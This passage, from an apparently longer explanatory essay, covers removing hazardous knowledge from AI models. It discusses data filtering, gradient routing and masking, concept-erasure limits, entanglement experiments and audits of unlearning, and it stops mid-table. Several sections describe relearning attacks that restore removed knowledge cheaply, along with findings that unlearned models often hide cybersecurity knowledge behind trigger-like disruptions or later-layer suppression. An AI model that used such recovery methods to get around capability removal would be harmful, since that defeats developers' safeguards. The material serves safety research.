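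The broken process also doesn't seem to be confined to one small part of the network. To match the effect that pruning throughout the model had on harmful answers, Orgad and colleagues had to prune 16 of Llama's 32 layers, and in the two Qwen models even the best half of the layers wasn't enough. By contrast, removing refusal weights from just five to seven consecutive layers worked as well as removing them throughout the model.

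Whether an ability is separable can also depend on the model. The same method removed Qwen-14B's ability to detect harmful requests while leaving most of its other abilities intact. In Llama, detection collapsed along with trivia accuracy and the coherence of the model's answers. A developer who finds a removable component in one model therefore can't assume that another model has a corresponding one.

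## Training a model so that the harmful part is separate

A developer can choose before training where a model will store harmful knowledge, instead of searching the finished model and accepting whatever arrangement training produced. Someone labels the texts that contain the unwanted knowledge, and the training procedure uses the labels to control which weights those texts can change. After training, the developer deletes those weights.

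There is also a practical reason to act during training. The post *bitter lessons from distillation robustifies unlearning* describes networks that gave the same outputs but had different histories. The one that had never learned the unwanted ability was slow to pick it up later. According to the post, robust removal after training may not be achievable, at least not efficiently, and the approaches that work are preventing the network from learning the ability or damaging the network enough to destroy the structure behind it.

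### Leaving the hazard out

The simplest use of labels is data filtering, and researchers often treat a filtered model as the standard that other methods should match.

O'Brien and colleagues filtered dual-use biology out of the training data for models of about seven billion weights. The models' general abilities did not suffer, and their scores on questions about hazardous biology stayed low through up to 10,000 steps, or some 300 million tokens, of further training meant to restore the knowledge. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, filtering can resist such attacks more than ten times as well as defences added after training.

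Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that someone who already has suitable text could train for ten thousand steps for less than $100 at current prices, so the amount of training is not much of an obstacle.

In their own study, researchers at the Institute, Oxford and elsewhere tested filtering on models that learn from protein sequences instead of words. They trained models of 8 million to 3 billion weights with and without viral proteins in the data. Filtering made the models worse at predicting viral proteins and left their predictions for other proteins almost unchanged. The gap on viral proteins grew with model size, because the unfiltered models improved faster than the filtered ones. Rathi and Radford had found the same trend in language models.

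The filter was selective, but further training on the excluded proteins restored nearly all of the lost performance, using under $80 of computing even for the largest model. The cost rose with model size, so it might become an obstacle for much larger models. Maiwald and colleagues trained only one model per setting, and they stress that their tests measure prediction, not the ability to cause harm.

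Filtering out only some viral families had an effect largely within those families, so what the model lacked depended on the labels. This is encouraging if the labels match the hazard, but they may not. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* reports that genome models can quickly recover some excluded knowledge by generalising between species of the same genus, and that a simple linear classifier can find dual-use signals in the representations of models already trained. A filter can therefore remove everything with a given label and still leave much of the hazard. This is compatible with the family-level result, since species within a genus have more in common than whole families do.

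### Gradient routing and selective gradient masking

Filtering depends on a classifier, and classifiers make mistakes. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) notes that O'Brien and colleagues' classifier for hazardous biology caught 98% of the relevant text, but only 44% of what it flagged was relevant, and using it meant discarding over 8% of the training data. A classifier that flagged less text would discard less data but miss more hazardous text, which could then change any weight in the model.

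Gradient routing, which Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues proposed in 2024, keeps the labelled texts in the training data but limits which weights they can change. During training, a network makes predictions about a text in a forward pass. A backward pass then computes the gradient, which measures how a small change to each weight would affect the error. Training normally uses the gradient to adjust every weight. Gradient routing blocks parts of it, depending on the text's label, so that labelled texts mainly change a reserved set of weights.

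The 2024 version blocks the gradient at the activations. This also distorts the gradients of weights further back in the network, and it still lets labelled texts change some weights outside the reserved set. Shilov and colleagues' variant, selective gradient masking, computes the whole gradient as usual and then discards the part that belongs to unreserved weights. It treats three kinds of text differently:

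| Text | Reserved weights in the forward pass | Weights the text changes |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the target domain | Active | Reserved weights only |
| Labelled as safe | Set to zero | Unreserved weights only |
| Unlabelled | Active | All weights |

After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero for good.

The rule for safe texts trains the network to work without its reserved weights, so the ablation should disrupt it less than it would disrupt an ordinary model.

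The rules also remove the earlier ambiguity about whether a model has separate neurons for biology and hazard or neurons that mix them, so nobody has to find out which arrangement the model learned. If every text containing h is labeled, only the reserved weights can learn h, and the unreserved weights have to produce g on their own.

### Removing biology from a model trained on Wikipedia

Shilov and colleagues tested the method by training a model with 254 million weights on 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia. Wikipedia's classifier sorted the articles by topic, and biology made up 3.7% of the tokens. In each layer, the researchers reserved for biology 64 of 4,096 MLP neurons and one of 32 attention heads, which move information between positions in a text. They labelled a tenth of the non-biology articles as safe and left the rest unlabelled.

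For comparison, they trained models on filtered data. A weak filter removed the biology articles, and a strict one also removed medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment. The table gives each model's compute penalty. A penalty of 95% means an ordinary model would need 95% less compute to predict the text equally well.

| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry, environment | General knowledge |
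|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95–96% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 95–96% | 67% | −15% |
| Selective gradient masking | 99% | 38% | 5–6% |

The filtered models have negative penalties on general knowledge because they spent the computing saved on biology on other subjects.

Masking removed more biology than the strict filter while keeping much more of the neighbouring sciences. It also did better when Shilov and colleagues compared the methods at equal levels of retained knowledge. But the choice is less clear for a developer who cares about medicine. Even the weak filter removed most of the biology, and it lost 7% on the neighbouring subjects instead of 38%. Shilov and colleagues concede that figures like these could make filtering look practical, but they reply that a frontier model might learn a great deal from the few texts a filter misses.

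They then tried to restore the models' knowledge of biology by training on an even mixture of biology and other text. It took 50 steps to undo the unlearning method that Li and colleagues published with WMDP. The weakly filtered model took 325 steps to reach the ordinary model's level, and the masked and strictly filtered models took 350. Those 350 steps used about 92 million tokens of biology, roughly two-thirds as much as the whole data set contained, so the attacker was close to teaching the subject from scratch.

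Some of this resistance could come from the masked model being slightly worse overall. To check, Shilov and colleagues stopped training the filtered models early, when their general knowledge matched the masked model's. In this comparison, the masked model relearned biology about as slowly as the weakly filtered one overall, though faster at the start. They think some of its biology knowledge had been removed only superficially. They also expect the method to fail, as filtering does, when a user supplies the missing knowledge in the prompt.

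Even before ablation, the masked model was poor at biology, with a penalty of 85%. The method had mostly stopped the model from learning biology well, rather than confining good biology knowledge to a removable part. A looser version, which let labelled texts change some shared weights, cut the penalty before ablation to 30%. After ablation, its penalty was 88%, compared with 99% for the stricter version, so it learned biology better but ablation removed less of what it had learned.

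### Modules for separate domains

Roland and colleagues wanted both halves of that bargain, a capable model for trusted users and a limited one for everyone else. Their gradient-routed auxiliary modules leave each layer's MLP in place as a core and add a small extra MLP for each domain. If a is the list of activations entering the MLP, the output is

core(a) + m₁·module₁(a) + m₂·module₂(a) + …,

where each m is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off.

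A batch of virology papers runs through the core and the virology module. It always updates the module, and with a set probability (one half in the main experiment) it also updates the core and the other shared weights. A batch of general text runs through the core, and one time in five it also runs through a randomly chosen module, so that the core learns to work with or without a module.

Roland and colleagues examined the choice to let half the virology batches change the core, using small models trained on children's stories, where each module held one kind of plot. They found that letting specialist batches change the core helps the model learn the specialist material but leaves more of it behind after ablation. They scored models by compute ratio, the fraction of an ordinary model's training needed to reach the same error, so 1 means no loss. When specialist batches never changed the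 core, the score was 0.88 on topics the model was meant to keep and 0.69 on topics it was meant to lose. When they always did, the scores were 1.04 and 0.89.

The stories also illustrate a successful ablation. In one, a man called Samuel wakes before dawn to a whirring sound outside his home. With the module for alien encounters on, the model has him meet a small glowing alien. When the module is turned off, he sees tiny robots working in the fields instead, and the writing is about as fluent.

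For a more realistic test, Roland and colleagues trained models with 800 million weights on 16 billion tokens of web text, code and scientific papers. They added about 40 million tokens for each of four domains: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a specialist codebase. The general papers had the same format as the specialist ones, so a module gained little by learning that format, which partly addresses the problem of badly matched harmless text.

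One model with modules performed about as well as five separately filtered models, using a fifth of the compute. Ablating a module also withstood retraining about as well as filtering did, while an unlearning method lost most of its effect. The retraining attack used only about half a million tokens per domain, and Roland and colleagues expect that more data would restore part of the knowledge even in filtered models.

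With complete labels, though, routing had no clear advantage over a simpler method. The researchers trained a core model on filtered data, froze it, and then trained a small add-on called a low-rank adapter for each domain. The adapters matched the modules on most scores but interfered with one another when combined. With all four modules on, virology performance stayed at the same level. The modules had never all been on together during training, and Roland and colleagues don't know why they combine so well.

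The researchers repeated the comparison at seven sizes from 50 million to 5 billion weights. As the models grew, both filtering and modules left them further behind an ordinary model on the removed domains, with little loss elsewhere. This may be because a small model improves on virology papers mostly by learning English and general science, which it can get from other text, while a large model also learns virology itself. The trend is encouraging, but the two largest sizes had only one run each. At 5 billion weights, the researchers also changed how they combined gradients, which raised the score for retained virology above the trend. They don't know whether later training, such as teaching a model to follow instructions, would weaken the separation.

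### When half the labels are missing

The strongest case for routing comes from training on partly labelled data. Roland and colleagues trained models with 400 million weights after removing the labels from half the data. Filtering and adapters had to treat the unlabelled half as general text. With modules, each unlabelled batch ran through the core and every module and could change all of them.

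After ablation, the model with modules scored 0.60 on the removed domains, where lower is better, against 0.85 for both filtering and adapters. On general text, where higher is better, it scored 0.96, against 0.99 for filtering. A score of 0.60 means the model still predicted specialist papers as well as an ordinary model 60% of the way through its training, though much of that ability presumably comes from knowing ordinary English. The 0.60 score can't be compared directly with the Wikipedia penalties, because Shilov and colleagues calculated those from models of several sizes.

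In a smaller experiment on missing labels, they trained a model with 64 million weights on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the target for removal, and left a fifth of the Spanish (144 million tokens) unlabelled. After ablation, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 tokens of it, so less than 1% of the unlabelled Spanish had in effect leaked into the remaining weights. Filtering out only the labelled Spanish would have let all of it leak. Leakage fell as model size rose from 8 to 64 million weights.

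Cloud and colleagues attribute such results to absorption. Once labelled texts have made a module specialise in virology, unlabelled virology texts should also change mainly that module, even though they can also change the core.

A toy calculation shows how part of this could work. Suppose that recalling a fact takes a total strength of 1, made up of c from the core and m from the module, and that each text containing the fact reduces the shortfall, 1 − c − m. A labelled text raises only m, while an unlabelled one raises m and c equally. If half the texts are labelled, m grows twice as fast as c, and training ends with m = 2/3 and c = 1/3. Ablating the module then leaves a third of the strength needed to recall the fact. Under filtering there is no module, so the unlabelled texts raise c to 1. The labelled texts limit how much the core learns because they raise m, which reduces the shortfall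 that would otherwise lead the unlabelled texts to raise c.

But absorption isn't guaranteed. If the core had ten weights that could each supply the fact as easily as the module's one, c would end at 5/6. For the module to absorb the fact despite a much larger core, it has to respond more strongly to virology than the core does.

Shilov and colleagues looked for such a difference in the bilingual model. They switched off the masking and measured the size of the updates that each language produced in each group of weights, relative to the weights' size. Spanish produced larger updates in the reserved weights and English in the others, as absorption predicts. However, they had trained this model with perfect labels, so the test shows what unlabelled text does once a separation exists, but not how the separation forms when labels are missing. The two languages also produced updates of similar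 size in the unreserved weights, which is hard to reconcile with such low leakage. Shilov and colleagues suggest that the direction of the updates matters as well as their size.

Roland and colleagues likewise treat absorption as a hypothesis that nobody has investigated directly in their models. They had to shrink each module from 10% to 1.25% of the size of an ordinary MLP to get good results with half the labels, so the advantage may depend on tuning.

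The texts left unlabelled may also differ from those a real classifier would miss. In both experiments, they were ordinary members of the target domain. A real classifier is more likely to miss unusual texts, such as a mostly harmless document that contains a hazardous detail. These resemble the labelled texts least, so a module trained on labelled texts should be worst at absorbing them. The Wikipedia experiment is closer to this situation because it used a real classifier, and masking had a smaller advantage in removing biology there.

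### Facts that share a passage

Labels usually apply to whole documents, but a document can contain both hazardous and harmless facts. Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, studied how the layout of the training text affects what a developer can later remove. They taught language models of two to seven billion weights the same facts about invented people in different written forms, without routing gradients, and then applied ordinary unlearning methods.

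The main score is about 0.5 when a method destroys the target facts and the other facts at the same rate. Scores were generally around 0.6 or higher when each training text contained a single fact. When each text was a biography that combined several facts, and the method had to remove only some of them, the score was close to 0.5 in all but one combination of model and data in the main comparison. Removing whole biographies worked better, as did removing single facts from biographies that gave each fact its own sentence.

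Wording also affected unlearning, which was harder when the model had been trained on three paraphrases of each target fact and easier when the other facts were paraphrased instead. Paraphrasing all the facts improved unlearning overall. Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that varied wording leads a model to store knowledge in a more structured way.

The facts were the same throughout, so failing to unlearn one of them doesn't show that it can't be separated from the others. The training text may never have presented them apart. This resembles the earlier result that two factors can't be told apart from data in which they always change together, except that the difficulty here is in what the model learned rather than in what an analyst can infer.

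These models learned the facts in a short round of additional training, so it is uncertain how far the results extend to knowledge from initial training. *Anatomy of Unlearning* (Borisiuk, Savchenko and colleagues, 2026) found that the two kinds of knowledge respond differently. Directly unlearning facts from initial training was unstable, and either the facts tended to return or the model tended to collapse. How far training has progressed may also matter. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (Liang and Li, 2026) reports that networks forget more selectively if they have "grokked", meaning that they began to generalise well long after fitting their training examples.

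A developer could use these findings by rewriting documents so that hazardous facts are in their own sentences, then labelling those sentences. But the developer would have to know before training which facts are hazardous, and Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri note that requests to remove something often come only after a model is in use.

### The labels define the component

The theorems on labels concern whether labelled data can identify a factor that already exists. Routing uses labels to create a component, so there will always be one to delete. Whether that component corresponds to the harmful capability depends on which texts are labelled.

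Suppose texts can contain ordinary biology g, advanced but harmless virology v, and hazardous know-how h. In an idealised model, the core learns everything in the unlabelled texts, and the module learns whatever else is in the labelled texts.

| Labelled texts contain | Unlabelled texts contain | Module supplies | Hazard after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| g, v, h | g | v and h | Gone |
| g, v, h | g, v | h | Gone |
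| g, v | g, h | v | Still there |

In the top row, the developer removes the hazard along with harmless virology. The middle row is the ideal, and it requires harmless virology papers among the unlabelled texts. In the bottom row, a classifier has flagged papers because they look technical and has missed hazardous ones written in plain language. The ablation removes what the classifier flagged, so the model loses harmless virology and keeps the hazard.

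The usual tests would not reveal this mistake, because researchers generally measure removal on new texts with the same label as the module's training texts. In the bottom row, the ablated model would do badly on new technical papers, and the developer would wrongly conclude that the removal had worked. The developer could detect the error only with a test that defines the hazard independently of the labels.

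So far, the targets have been subjects and languages, such as biology, Spanish and Lisp, rather than hazards. These are useful for testing the method, but even a virology archive is presumably mostly harmless. Shilov and colleagues say their models were too small for meaningful results on WMDP, so they measured how well the models predicted text instead. Wybitul and colleagues use gradient masking for a different purpose, to control how entangled two subjects are and measure the collateral damage of unlearning.

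### Passwords, tigers and software flaws

The infusion pump's password is the best case for routing. The developer labels the service manuals that print it, and the core learns how the pump works from the rest of the training data. If one of those manuals also contains the only explanation of an alarm, the module will learn that too, unless the developer labels only the sentence containing the password. An unlabelled copy of the password on a forum would defeat a filter. It might do less damage with routing if absorption works for a single arbitrary string, but nobody has shown that it does.

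In the tiger case, labelling texts about tigers puts the name and any facts particular to tigers into the module. The core still learns the two benign pieces from texts about cats and zebras, so a model that can combine them can still recognise a tiger after ablation. Labelling the cat texts as well would prevent this, but ablation would then also remove the model's knowledge of cats. If combining the pieces requires a technique that appears only in the labelled texts, the module could hold that technique, and ablation would remove it.

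Suppose the developer labels texts about attacking software flaws but not texts about repairing them. The core learns to find flaws from the repair texts, while the module learns what is peculiar to the attack texts, such as their vocabulary and format, and perhaps some specialist facts. Deleting the module makes the model worse at writing attack tutorials but no worse at finding flaws. If the developer labels both kinds of text, the module learns to find flaws, and deleting it also removes the model's ability to repair them. For such cases, Roland and colleagues propose controlling access to the module, so whoever controls it must decide which users to trust with the skill. For example, a hospital's security team could use the model with the cybersecurity module on, while an anonymous user gets it with the module off.

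## What removal costs when harmful and benign knowledge overlap

Better labels would have helped the developer who deleted the rotated factor u, because biology and hazard were separate in that case and the developer just couldn't tell them apart from the texts. Better labels wouldn't help with the skill of finding software flaws, because both attack and repair need it. When harmful and benign tasks share something, even a developer who knows exactly what they share has to either lose some benign ability or leave some harmful ability in place.

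How much benign knowledge a model loses when harmful knowledge is removed depends on what counts as removal, and on whether the two overlap in the subject itself or only in the way the model learned it.

### Erasing every trace of a concept

The strictest kind of removal leaves no information about whether the concept was present. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) works out how much other information a model's representations lose as a result. For example, a company that screens job applications might want to erase applicants' gender from its model's representations and keep everything else.

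Let X be the original representation, A the concept, and Z = f(X) what remains after erasure. The entropy H(X) is the amount of information in X, in bits, and the mutual information I(Z; A) is the number of bits that Z gives about A. Erasure is perfect if I(Z; A) = 0, and in that case

I(Z; X) ≤ H(X | A).

The right-hand side is the information in X that someone who already knew A would still lack. The proof splits what Z reveals about X and A together in two ways:

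I(Z; X) + I(Z; A | X) = I(Z; A) + I(Z; X | A).

Here I(Z; A | X) is zero because the eraser takes only X as input, and I(Z; A) is zero because the erasure is perfect. This leaves I(Z; X) = I(Z; X | A), which cannot exceed H(X | A).

As a small example, let the bit g record whether a text contains advanced biology, and the bit h whether it contains hazardous know-how. Each property appears in half the texts, and the representation records only these two bits. The table shows what can remain after h is perfectly erased, depending on how often the bits agree.

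| Texts in which g and h agree | Information before erasure | Most that can remain | Best accuracy in guessing g afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.00 bits | 1.00 bit | 100% |
| 75% | 1.81 bits | 0.81 bits | 75% |
| 90% | 1.47 bits | 0.47 bits | 60% |
| 99% | 1.08 bits | 0.08 bits | 51% |

At 50% agreement the bits are independent, so the eraser can drop h and keep g. At 90% it can't keep g, because g alone predicts h nine times out of ten. The eraser can reach the limit of 0.47 bits by keeping only whether the two bits agree, but this reveals nothing about either bit on its own, so the surviving information is useless for biology. An eraser designed to preserve g does slightly better, but guesses of g from its output would be right at most 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

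This standard is stricter than a developer needs when removing hazardous knowledge. Deleting h and keeping g would be an excellent result, even though g still predicts h. If a text is about advanced biology, the original is more likely to have contained dangerous details, but knowing the topic doesn't reveal them.

The paper also covers relaxed erasure, which allows some information about A to survive. If u bits of X survive, at least u − H(X | A) bits about A survive too. Keeping g keeps 1 bit, so at 90% agreement at least 0.53 bits about h must leak. That is exactly what g reveals about h, so no eraser that keeps as much could leak less. The severe losses in the table therefore come from hiding which texts were hazardous. An employer may have to hide gender in this sense, but someone removing know-how from a model usually doesn't need to hide which texts were hazardous.

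### A bound from overlapping activations

A developer who only wants to stop a model from producing something may still damage its neighbours. Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026), in *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, derive a lower limit on this damage for models that generate images from text prompts. In their main example, the developer wants to remove horses and keep donkeys. The limit is

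γ ≥ κ(1 − ε)/L.

- κ is the share of the horse region, by volume, that overlaps with the regions of other concepts. A concept's region consists of the activations, at one layer and one step of image generation, for prompts that produce the concept, plus a margin of fixed width.
- ε is the highest chance, over all prompts, that the edited model still draws a horse.
- γ is the average distance by which the edit moves the activations for prompts about other concepts.
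- L is the fastest rate at which the chance of drawing a concept can change as the activations move.

If L were 0.01 per unit of distance and ε were 0.05, the average displacement would be at least 77 units for horses, with an estimated κ of 0.81, and at least 26 units for castles, with an estimated κ of 0.27.

Wang and colleagues start with a prompt that reliably produced a horse before erasure. After erasure, the probability that it does so is at most ε, a drop of at least 1 − ε, so the activations must have moved by at least (1 − ε)/L. A share κ of the horse region also belongs to other concepts. They infer that the activations move by at least this much for at least a share κ of prompts about other concepts, which gives the bound.

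The inference from volume to prompts is the weakest step. If there were 50 other concepts, equally common in prompts, and only donkeys overlapped with horses, donkeys could cover 81% of the horse region but account for only 2% of the prompts in the average. The full proof uses a further regularity assumption, which would have to exclude cases like this.

One of the paper's measurements suggests that this step overestimates how far other prompts move. TRUST, a method that fine-tunes only the neurons associated with the target, moved activations by an average of 15.8 units for horse prompts, 8.8 for related animals and 3.1 for unrelated concepts. If 81% of the other prompts had moved as far as the horse prompts did, their average would have been at least 12.8. This shows that the overlap in volume can be greater than the overlap among prompts people write. It doesn't contradict the theorem,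 which uses the smallest displacement in the horse region, not the average.

The first step also has a gap. A prompt counts as part of the horse region if a sampled image contains a horse, so the region can include prompts that produce horses only 30% of the time. For those prompts, erasure needs to reduce the chance of a horse by much less. The theorem handles this by assuming that a successful erasure moves every activation in the region by at least some minimum distance. Wang and colleagues checked that assumption on six erasure methods, but only for erasing horses.

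### Thirteen ways to erase a horse

The experiments are more informative than the bound. Wang and colleagues tested thirteen removal methods on Stable Diffusion v1.4, each with five targets: dogs, bears, horses, cats and castles. Direct prompts named the target, while indirect prompts described only its usual context, such as a jockey at a racetrack. Other prompts named neighbouring or unrelated concepts. They generated about 200 images for each kind of prompt. The table shows results for five of the methods, averaged over the five targets.

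| Method | Direct prompts that no longer gave the target | Indirect prompts that still gave it | Neighbours preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 0% | 59% | 100% |
| UCE | 81% | 11% | 89% |
| SEOT | 83% | 25% | 85% |
| AdvUnlearn | 99% | 9% | 72% |
| SLD | 100% | 1% | 59% |
| STEREO | 100% | 4% | 18% |

None of the thirteen methods averaged above 90% on direct prompts while preserving more than 80% of the neighbours. TRUST came closest, at 94% and 76%.

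The pattern fits a trade-off, but overlap can't explain all the damage. SLD erased the targets about as well as STEREO and let fewer through on indirect prompts, but it preserved more than three times as many neighbours. So at least 40 percentage points of STEREO's damage were avoidable on the same model. STEREO also preserved only 32% of the neighbours of castles, which overlap little with other concepts.

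The evidence that damage grows with overlap is suggestive. STEREO's neighbour preservation fell steadily as estimated overlap rose, from 32% for castles to 2% for dogs, which have the highest overlap. Neighbours' activations moved 76 units when STEREO erased castles and 233 to 257 when it erased the four animals, roughly in proportion to κ. But the four animals have similar values of κ, so the proportionality depends mostly on the result for castles. When Wang and colleagues added five targets with intermediate overlaps and tested four methods, average preservation fell only from 65% to 59% as overlap rose.

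Overlap for the same concept also varies between models. The estimated κ for castles is 0.27 in Stable Diffusion v1.4 and 0.72 in the newer SDXL. The study covered only objects and animals, so it is unclear how large κ would be for hazardous concepts or in a language model.

### Erasing only on some inputs

An eraser does less damage if it acts only when needed. *SCOPE* (Cai, Kim and colleagues, 2026) proves a limit for erasers that make the same linear change to every input, then shows how to avoid it. The goal is to make networks that classify images, faces or voices unable to recognise some of the classes.

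A fixed eraser has to remove the directions that distinguish the forgotten classes from one another. The network may also read the retained classes from those directions. Cai and colleagues define the retain cost as the average squared change in the scores of the retained classes. If the activations for retained inputs are spread equally in all directions, the lowest possible cost is

Σᵢ cos²θᵢ · ρᵢ,

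where the θᵢ are the angles between the two sets of directions and ρᵢ measures how strongly the retained scores depend on the i-th one. With a single direction, the cost is zero at 90 degrees, a quarter of ρ at 60 degrees, and all of ρ at 0 degrees. The formula predicted the measured cost well in every benchmark, explaining at least 93% of its variance.

The way round the limit is to multiply the erasure by a gate. If P projects onto the directions to remove, the edited activations are

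M(z) = z − g(z)Pz,

where g(z) is near 1 for inputs that the network reads as a forgotten class and near 0 for the rest. A gate that never made a mistake would cost the retained classes nothing. In a test on speech recordings with ten forgotten speakers, the fixed version left 80.9% accuracy on the retained speakers and the gated one 92.4%. In both cases, a new linear classifier trained on the edited activations recognised none of the forgotten speakers.

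This shows that overlapping directions don't always force damage, but the result doesn't carry over easily to dual-use knowledge. Each recording belongs to exactly one speaker, so there is a right answer for the gate to find. But a request to find a flaw in code may be the same whether the person means to repair the flaw or exploit it. The gate also leaves the network's weights unchanged, so anyone who has downloaded them can remove the gate.

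This workaround doesn't overturn the theorem for image models, which is meant to cover input-dependent methods too. But it shows that the theorem depends on assuming that everything in the horse region must move. Without that assumption, an edit that can distinguish donkey prompts from horse prompts wouldn't have to move the donkeys.

Partial overlap doesn't force damage when a developer edits the weights either, at least not in one small step. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Can It Be?*, compare two directions of change in the weights: the one that raises a model's error on the forget set fastest, and the one that raises its error on the retain set fastest. Let φ be the angle between them. Let q be the amount of forgetting the developer demands from a step, as a fraction of the most that a step of that size could produce. Their condition for unavoidable damage to the retain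 set then reduces, for angles up to 90 degrees, to

sin φ < q.

At an angle of 30 degrees, the developer can demand up to half the maximum forgetting without harming the retain set, and at 6 degrees, about a tenth. If the forget and retain sets are identical, the angle is zero and any forgetting causes damage. Partial overlap mainly slows unlearning. But this result is a linear approximation for a single step, and Chen and colleagues note that the two goals can become harder to reconcile as unlearning continues. An average over the retain set can also stay level while the model loses specific knowledge, as Li and colleagues' model lost introductory virology.

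### Six models that differ in entanglement

Studies of entanglement had usually compared different data or unlearning methods on the same model, but Wybitul and colleagues kept the data and methods the same and varied the model. They trained six language models, each with 254 million weights, on the same English Wikipedia articles, using selective gradient masking to separate biology from everything else to different degrees. One model had no masking, and the others had it for the last 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of their training. Unlike the technique's developers, they didn't delete the weights reserved for biology afterwards.

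To check that this worked, they used three measures of how far apart the models' final activations for biology articles were from those for other articles. All three showed more separation with more masking. The largest change came between 40% and 60% masking, so the six models fall into two groups rather than an even scale.

They then applied three ordinary unlearning methods to every model, without using any information about how the models had been trained. Weighted gradient ascent raises the error on biology, concentrating on words the model predicts confidently, and lowers it on other text. Weight divergence regularisation trains on other text while pushing the weights away from their original values. RMU, which Li and colleagues introduced with WMDP, steers activations for biology towards random directions and keeps other activations close to their original values. Wybitul and colleagues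 tried four to six settings of each method, with five random seeds per setting. They stopped a run once its error on biology slightly exceeded that of a model trained without biology, because any further rise would only reflect general damage.

The comparison fixes the rise in biology error at 0.4, which means the typical probability of the correct next token has fallen by about a third. The table shows how much less the most disentangled models lost on other subjects than the model without masking.

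| Unlearning method | Reduction in retain cost | Qualification |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted gradient ascent | About 4 times | The two groups of models separate clearly |
| RMU | About 4 times | The model with 20% masking did as well as the disentangled group |
| Weight divergence regularisation | About 1.3 times | The error bars overlap |

This is the best evidence so far that entanglement inside a model causes collateral damage. Because the articles were the same throughout, some of the damage from unlearning biology came from how a model had learned it, not from the subject itself. On medicine, chemistry and environmental science, which the methods did nothing to protect, the models ranked in the same order under two of the methods, but the RMU results were less clear.

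Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that masking may have changed other properties of the models. Localisation is an obvious candidate, because masking steers biology knowledge into a small reserved set of weights. An unlearning method might do less damage because the knowledge is stored in fewer places, and this design can't separate that explanation from entanglement. They also trained only one model at each level of masking, so the five seeds measure variation in unlearning but not in training.

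The experiment also measures forgetting by prediction error alone, which rises whether a method removes knowledge or only suppresses it. RMU did about a hundred times less damage to other subjects than weight divergence regularisation, but further training quickly undid RMU in a similar model that Shilov and colleagues tested. A method can therefore appear to remove harmful knowledge with little damage to overlapping benign knowledge when it has left the structure they share in place.

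### Whether the knowledge is gone

In 2024, Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger tested whether unlearning removes facts from a model's weights. They trained unlearned models on some of the supposedly removed facts, then asked about others that couldn't be inferred from the first group. Accuracy returned to 88% of its original level, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese press report. The extra training hadn't supplied the answers, so the weights must still have contained them.

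In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap investigated the mechanism in publicly released models that had undergone unlearning for WMDP-cyber, the cybersecurity part of the benchmark. They concluded that most of the methods appear to hide hazardous knowledge instead of removing it. 凤凰网 reports that some models scored close to 25% when asked to choose A, B, C or D, which looks like complete forgetting. It also reports that when the researchers compared the probability each model gave to the text of each answer, 14 of the 23 models still ranked the correct answer first on most of the questions they had got right before unlearning.

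The methods hid knowledge in two broad ways. In some models, text about cybersecurity disrupted the internal processing, much as a trigger phrase activates a backdoor. The models that failed the ordinary test most thoroughly tended to be of this kind. In others, the right answer seemed to form in the middle layers before later layers suppressed it. Reversing small parts of these changes restored many of the answers.

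When the researchers disrupted the neurons involved in recalling who wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, the model named Borges, another Latin American author, instead of García Márquez. This interference was deeper than in most of the unlearned models, where the preferred answer had not changed. For 15 of the 18 facts tested, though, removal of this kind required changing between 44 and 273 neurons, some of which presumably serve other facts too.

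The other nine models may have lost the knowledge, or may retain it in a way this test doesn't detect. Ranking four answers is also easier than producing one, so a model that passes may still be of little help to an attacker. But Microsoft Research's *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026) describes a similar gap in a controlled study. Standard tests suggested that a model had forgotten specific information, although changing the questions or prompting strategically suggested that it hadn't.

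Audits of a model's activations suggest the same conclusion, although they are harder to interpret. In *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026) trained linear classifiers to tell from an unlearned model's activations whether a text belonged to the forget set. The classifiers could still do this after every major unlearning method tested, on invented author profiles, news articles and Harry Potter material.

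To measure what unlearning had changed, they compared the activations before and after, B and U, as sources of information about membership Y:

I(Y; B) = information only in B + information in both,

I(Y; U) = information only in U + information in both.

Goel and colleagues call the information found only in B "unlearned knowledge" and the information found in both models "residual knowledge". If B gives 0.9 bits, U gives 0.7 and they share 0.6, unlearning has removed 0.3 bits and left 0.6. The other 0.1 bits in U are new, and could be a trace of unlearning itself in how U processes the forgotten texts. In practice they estimate a lower bound on the shared part, so a high estimate suggests that knowledge remains, but a low one doesn't prove that it was removed. *An Information Theoretic Evaluation Metric for Strong Unlearning* (Jeon, Jeung and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar index based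 on how much information intermediate features contain about the labels to be forgotten.

But a model can represent a difference between texts without having learned from them. Cai and colleagues retrained their classifiers from scratch without 20 of the classes. Using the new networks' activations, linear classifiers could still distinguish those classes with 68% to 98% accuracy, where guessing would give 5%. The networks had learned from other faces and voices how faces and voices differ. A language model that had never seen a hazardous protocol would probably still represent it differently from a soup recipe, which would be useful to a developer who wants the model to recognise dangerous requests. The audit by Goel and colleagues is more than a test of recognition because residual knowledge correlated strongly with how easily known attacks could reconstruct the forgotten data.

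### Telling the causes apart

Removal can fail because the target was not identified, because harmful and benign knowledge really overlap, or because the method is weak, and the evidence is usually enough to guess which. If another method does better on the same model with the same data, the first method was too weak. If better-matched forget and retain sets solve the problem, the original sets did not isolate the harmful knowledge. If the damage to benign knowledge shrinks when only the model changes, the first model had entangled knowledge that can be learned separately. If the damage persists through all of these changes, the overlap is probably in the subject itself.

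| Failure | Likely main cause | Reason |
|---|---|---|
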